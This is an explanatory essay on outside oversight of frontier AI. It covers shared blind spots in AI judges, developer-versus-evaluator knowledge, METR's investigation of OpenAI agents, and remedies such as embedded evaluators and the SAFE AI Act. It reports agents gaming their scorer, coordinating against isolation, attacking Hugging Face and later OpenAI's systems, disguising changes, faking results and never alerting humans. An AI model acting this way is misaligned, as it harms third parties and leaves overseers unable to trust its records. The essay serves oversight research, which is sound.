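Repeating the measurement for each generation of models would address the disagreement most directly. If the share of faults that both judges miss kept falling as models improved, that would justify relying on AI judges for step-by-step oversight. If each judge missed fewer faults but the share missed by both did not fall, the sceptics would be right that better judges were mostly agreeing with each other more often.

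The answer also depends on who plants the faults. A model asked to invent subtle errors will tend to produce ones it can recognise, and a related judge may recognise them too. This is another reason to include real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed.

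## What developers know and what outsiders can check

If AI judges share too many of the mistakes they are supposed to catch, people have to provide the independent verdict. But most of the people who know enough about a frontier model to judge it work for the company that built it. Optimists think outsiders could reach their own conclusions if companies gave them enough access, while sceptics expect outsiders either to depend on the company or to misunderstand what it shows them.

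### What only developers know and what nobody knows

A developer has the model's weights, the logs of what it did and its training history. The developer can also replay an incident with one fact changed, as Anthropic did after its models attacked outside companies. An outsider needs permission to examine these materials or run such a test.

A developer that has the records can still misunderstand them. Anthropic had the full transcripts of those attacks and still had to retract some of its first statements about them. A developer also has a stake in what the records show.

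| Question | What the developer knows | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which data and rewards shaped the model? | Most of the answer | The training records |
| What did the model do during an incident? | Whatever the logs captured | Complete logs and time to search them |
| Why did it do that? | Part of the answer, from its reasoning and from replays | Permission to experiment on the model |
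| Would a more capable successor undermine human control? | Very little | Methods that nobody has yet |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. That would help a great deal with the first three questions, but an outsider who knew everything Anthropic knows would still be unsure about the last.

A law could force a company to hand over its training records, but not answers it does not have. When a company says that a risk is low, outsiders often cannot tell whether it has strong private evidence or is making an educated guess.

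### Producing evidence before verifying claims

Suppose a company says it has found no sign that its model would resist human control. To verify this, an outsider would have to know where the company looked and what it would have counted as a sign. A more useful claim would be that the company's monitors catch nine in ten planted attempts to switch off logging, and that they checked 10,000 tasks and found no real attempts. An outsider could repeat that test and might get a different result.

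Cotra argues that companies' current claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Asking outsiders to audit safety cases is therefore premature. Outsiders should first produce evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them.

Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Competing companies could then learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress than company staff do, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator investigated properly or was being friendly to the company, which they can't do if it publishes only a verdict.

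Publishing some evidence could help attackers, and a published test may end up in a model's training data. Developers and evaluators can reduce the second risk by keeping test questions secret, even from the company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. But secret questions are harder for other scientists to criticise.

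### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how far this approach can go. It reports what three outside investigators learned about the conduct of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators were Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

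The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the test itself had encouraged them.

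Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how outside access can lead to useful results. METR's early visits show the difficulty. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and soon had about 285, but they did not know how much of the incident these covered.

To check how much of the relevant activity the transcripts covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from a message board that the agents had used and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search that they could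 understand.

This time METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a probable author. One message remained untraced, so the share of messages from missing agents could still be as high as about 5 percent. The check also covered only one message board. The agents communicated elsewhere too, and METR did not carefully investigate OpenAI's estimate of how much.

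### What the investigators found

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. They attacked mainly to learn how that program worked.

The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks with a cheat they had found within hours. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

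Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained faked results. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. Outsiders who read a model's logs are therefore sometimes reading records the model could influence.

### Relying on the model under investigation

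Many of the transcripts were millions of words long or close to it. If they averaged 2 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 87 years to finish them. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5 percent of the agents in the attack.

The analysis agents made mistakes that people took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent had disguised it. An early search for deception missed the faked results, and the investigators found them only on their last visit.

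Checking this work was difficult because the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and the underlying messages made little sense without context. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but without AI help, METR could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available.

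The main numbers are probably sound, since several come from counts and searches that the investigators could test. The accounts of what agents were thinking deserve less confidence. For example, the analysis classified 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as wanting information about the scorer, but nobody had time to inspect those classifications carefully. Cotra says a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as its authors can. This is partly because they published so much, and partly because they relied so much on summaries themselves.

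### What the investigation left out

The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent a repeat, the agents' use of similar message boards since May, or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

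Some of these gaps came from the agreement with OpenAI, and a longer investigation could fill them. Others would be harder to fill. The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. So they could not replay the incident with small changes, the way Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to the conclusions. The report notes that OpenAI redacted information about how the main model was trained and used, which might have helped readers understand why it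 behaved as it did.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash, imposed by law if companies refuse.

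Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also drew attention to what OpenAI had yet to disclose. Still, outsiders had much more to rely on than OpenAI's word, because the investigators measured how incomplete the first data were, obtained better data and reported findings that embarrassed the company.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

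The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, and 211 of these described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company.

Of the 211 findings in the study, 179 involved a risk that met the study's standard for significance. In 154 of those 179 cases (86 percent), the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

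Companies may have quietly acted on some of the other 86 percent of the significant findings, because a company may not want to advertise a flaw or credit a critic. If they dealt with half of those 154 cases, they would have addressed about 57 percent of the significant findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether the true figure is closer to 14 or 57 percent, and a regulator cannot rely on a fix that no outsider can confirm.

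Even a visible change may have had another cause. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, but it had good reason to do so even without METR's report. *Evaluating AI Capabilities*, from the advocacy group Torchbearer Community, argues more broadly that a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect companies more than the public. That could happen if a company advertised its evaluators but disregarded their findings.

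### Money, ties and expertise

In September Anthropic announced that it would bring in evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

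*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government money would be better. In its October update, Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A large consulting firm can afford to lose one client, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Ordinary auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but they work under established rules. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

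METR works unpaid, but it needs the companies' permission. Six of its staff now work at Anthropic with employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

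Such terms were in dispute only days earlier. Citing Reuters, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has already worked with decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose large cuts to their reports.

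The companies also discussed banning evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. A ban would make it harder for evaluators to carry secrets to a competitor, but it would also prevent any one team from comparing how two companies handle the same problem.

Evaluators' personal ties are another concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long been interested in AI risk. Staff also move between AI companies and the groups that test them. In a discussion under *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, one commenter replies that financial regulators similarly hire from Wall Street because few other people have the expertise. The commenter gives more weight to the complaint that evaluators fear losing access to models if they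 speak out.

Withheld findings seem a greater concern than the possible bias from a shared background. Readers can check an evaluator's judgement for bias if it publishes its evidence, but they cannot check a finding it kept to itself to protect its access.

There may also be too few outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often get limited access, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need white-box access because models can recognise tests.

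*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information. But *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation, and more access would not remove them.

### A standards body, government evaluators and a board seat

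People have proposed or tried several ways to strengthen outside oversight of AI companies. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has called for a standards body. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Paul Christiano, whose research on supervising AI is the basis for much of the case for step-by-step oversight, has joined OpenAI's board.

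| Remedy | Independence | Ability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators whom a company invites | Weak if the company pays them or can send them away | Varies with the team | Deep, while the company agrees |
| A standards body | Depends on who funds and runs it | Shared methods, where good ones exist | None unless a law or contract adds it |
| Government evaluators inside companies | Strong towards the company, but not towards the government | Depends on recruiting scarce specialists | Deep, as a legal right |
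| A specialist on the board | Limited, because directors have duties to the organisation | High, if the specialist has time | Broad, but mostly confidential |

A standards body would have trouble deciding how safe a model must be. Cotra thinks researchers first need a shared picture of the present danger and of what companies are doing about it. But a standards body could start sooner on rules for what data evaluators receive, who chooses their questions and how they disclose redactions. None of these rules requires a theory of alignment, and METR's experience suggests what several of them should be.

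The SAFE AI Act would make the biggest change to access, because a company could no longer end an evaluation by withdrawing its invitation. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. That is a long time in this field, since Anthropic alone has released several generations of models in 2026.

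The government would also have to find staff. Someone who helped set up the federal AI safety effort in 2023 says in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the effort needed teams working inside and alongside the companies but lacked the money and access. The act would provide the access, but Congress would still have to pay salaries that could attract specialists away from AI companies.

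Government evaluators are not necessarily open about their work either. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that the US government already uses a largely secret framework to decide which frontier models companies can release. The campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records only after a formal request and a lawsuit. A secret government evaluation may be independent of the company, but the public can't judge it any better than it can judge a company's own report.

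Christiano's seat gives him a direct part in the company's decisions, which the other remedies do not offer. He can ask for evidence and vote on what to do about it, and few people are better placed to notice a weak argument about alignment. But a director normally has to keep the organisation's secrets and consider its interests, and has only one vote among several. The appointment gives OpenAI a more capable internal overseer, but outsiders will learn what Christiano sees only if OpenAI allows it or something goes badly enough wrong to cause a public dispute.

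### Keeping a distance from inside

An evaluator who works in a company's offices will understand the company better than one who visits for two days. But after a year there, the evaluator may have made friends on the staff and come to accept the company's assumptions, which would make their agreement with the company weaker evidence than it seems.

Regulators could limit this by rotating the evaluators who work inside the company and paying them from a common fund. They could also have one team collect evidence inside the company and a second team, with no contact with the company's staff, read that evidence and write a separate conclusion. The second team would know less, but it would have no relationship with the company to protect. If it could not follow how the first team reached its verdict, regulators would have reason to question that verdict.

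The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal that companies systematically log cases in which agents act against their developers' intentions, and that the most serious ones be investigated in more depth. If a company decides which cases are serious enough to investigate, it can withhold the worst ones. An evaluator inside the company who could read the whole log and choose the incident and dates to examine would avoid the main restriction that METR accepted from OpenAI.

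### Testing the evaluators

Companies and evaluators could test how well outside evaluation works. A few senior people at a company could arrange harmless breaches of its safety rules, such as an unreported change to a monitor, and record them in a sealed file. Evaluators embedded in the company, with access like an employee's, would not know when to expect them. If the evaluators found 18 of 20 breaches, the public would have some reason to trust a report from them that the company had followed its rules, but if they found only three, such access would be much less useful than it sounds.

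Outsiders could use a public register to answer the question that the Belfer Center's data leave open. Evaluators would enter each serious finding, the company would have a fixed time to reply, and the same evaluators would then repeat the test. Details that could help attackers could stay confidential for a while. After a year or two, anyone could count how many problems had gone away, whether or not the company had credited anyone.

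Neither test would show whether evaluators understand the models themselves. To find out, three groups could write down predictions about a new model before its release: the developer's staff, outsiders with full access, and outsiders who see only what the developer publishes. They might predict how often the model will cheat on unfamiliar tasks, or how its behaviour will change when it has more time. A separate group would run the tests and score the predictions.

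If the staff did best and the outsiders with full access came close, the companies would have useful knowledge that outsiders can gain through access, and laws that guarantee access would be well worth having. If full access helped the outsiders little while the staff still did much better, the evaluators would need more expertise or more time. If all three groups did badly, the main problem would be that nobody yet understands the models well enough, and placing evaluators inside the companies would not solve it. There would be little reason to trust a group to predict a rare attempt to escape human control if it could not predict common behaviour.
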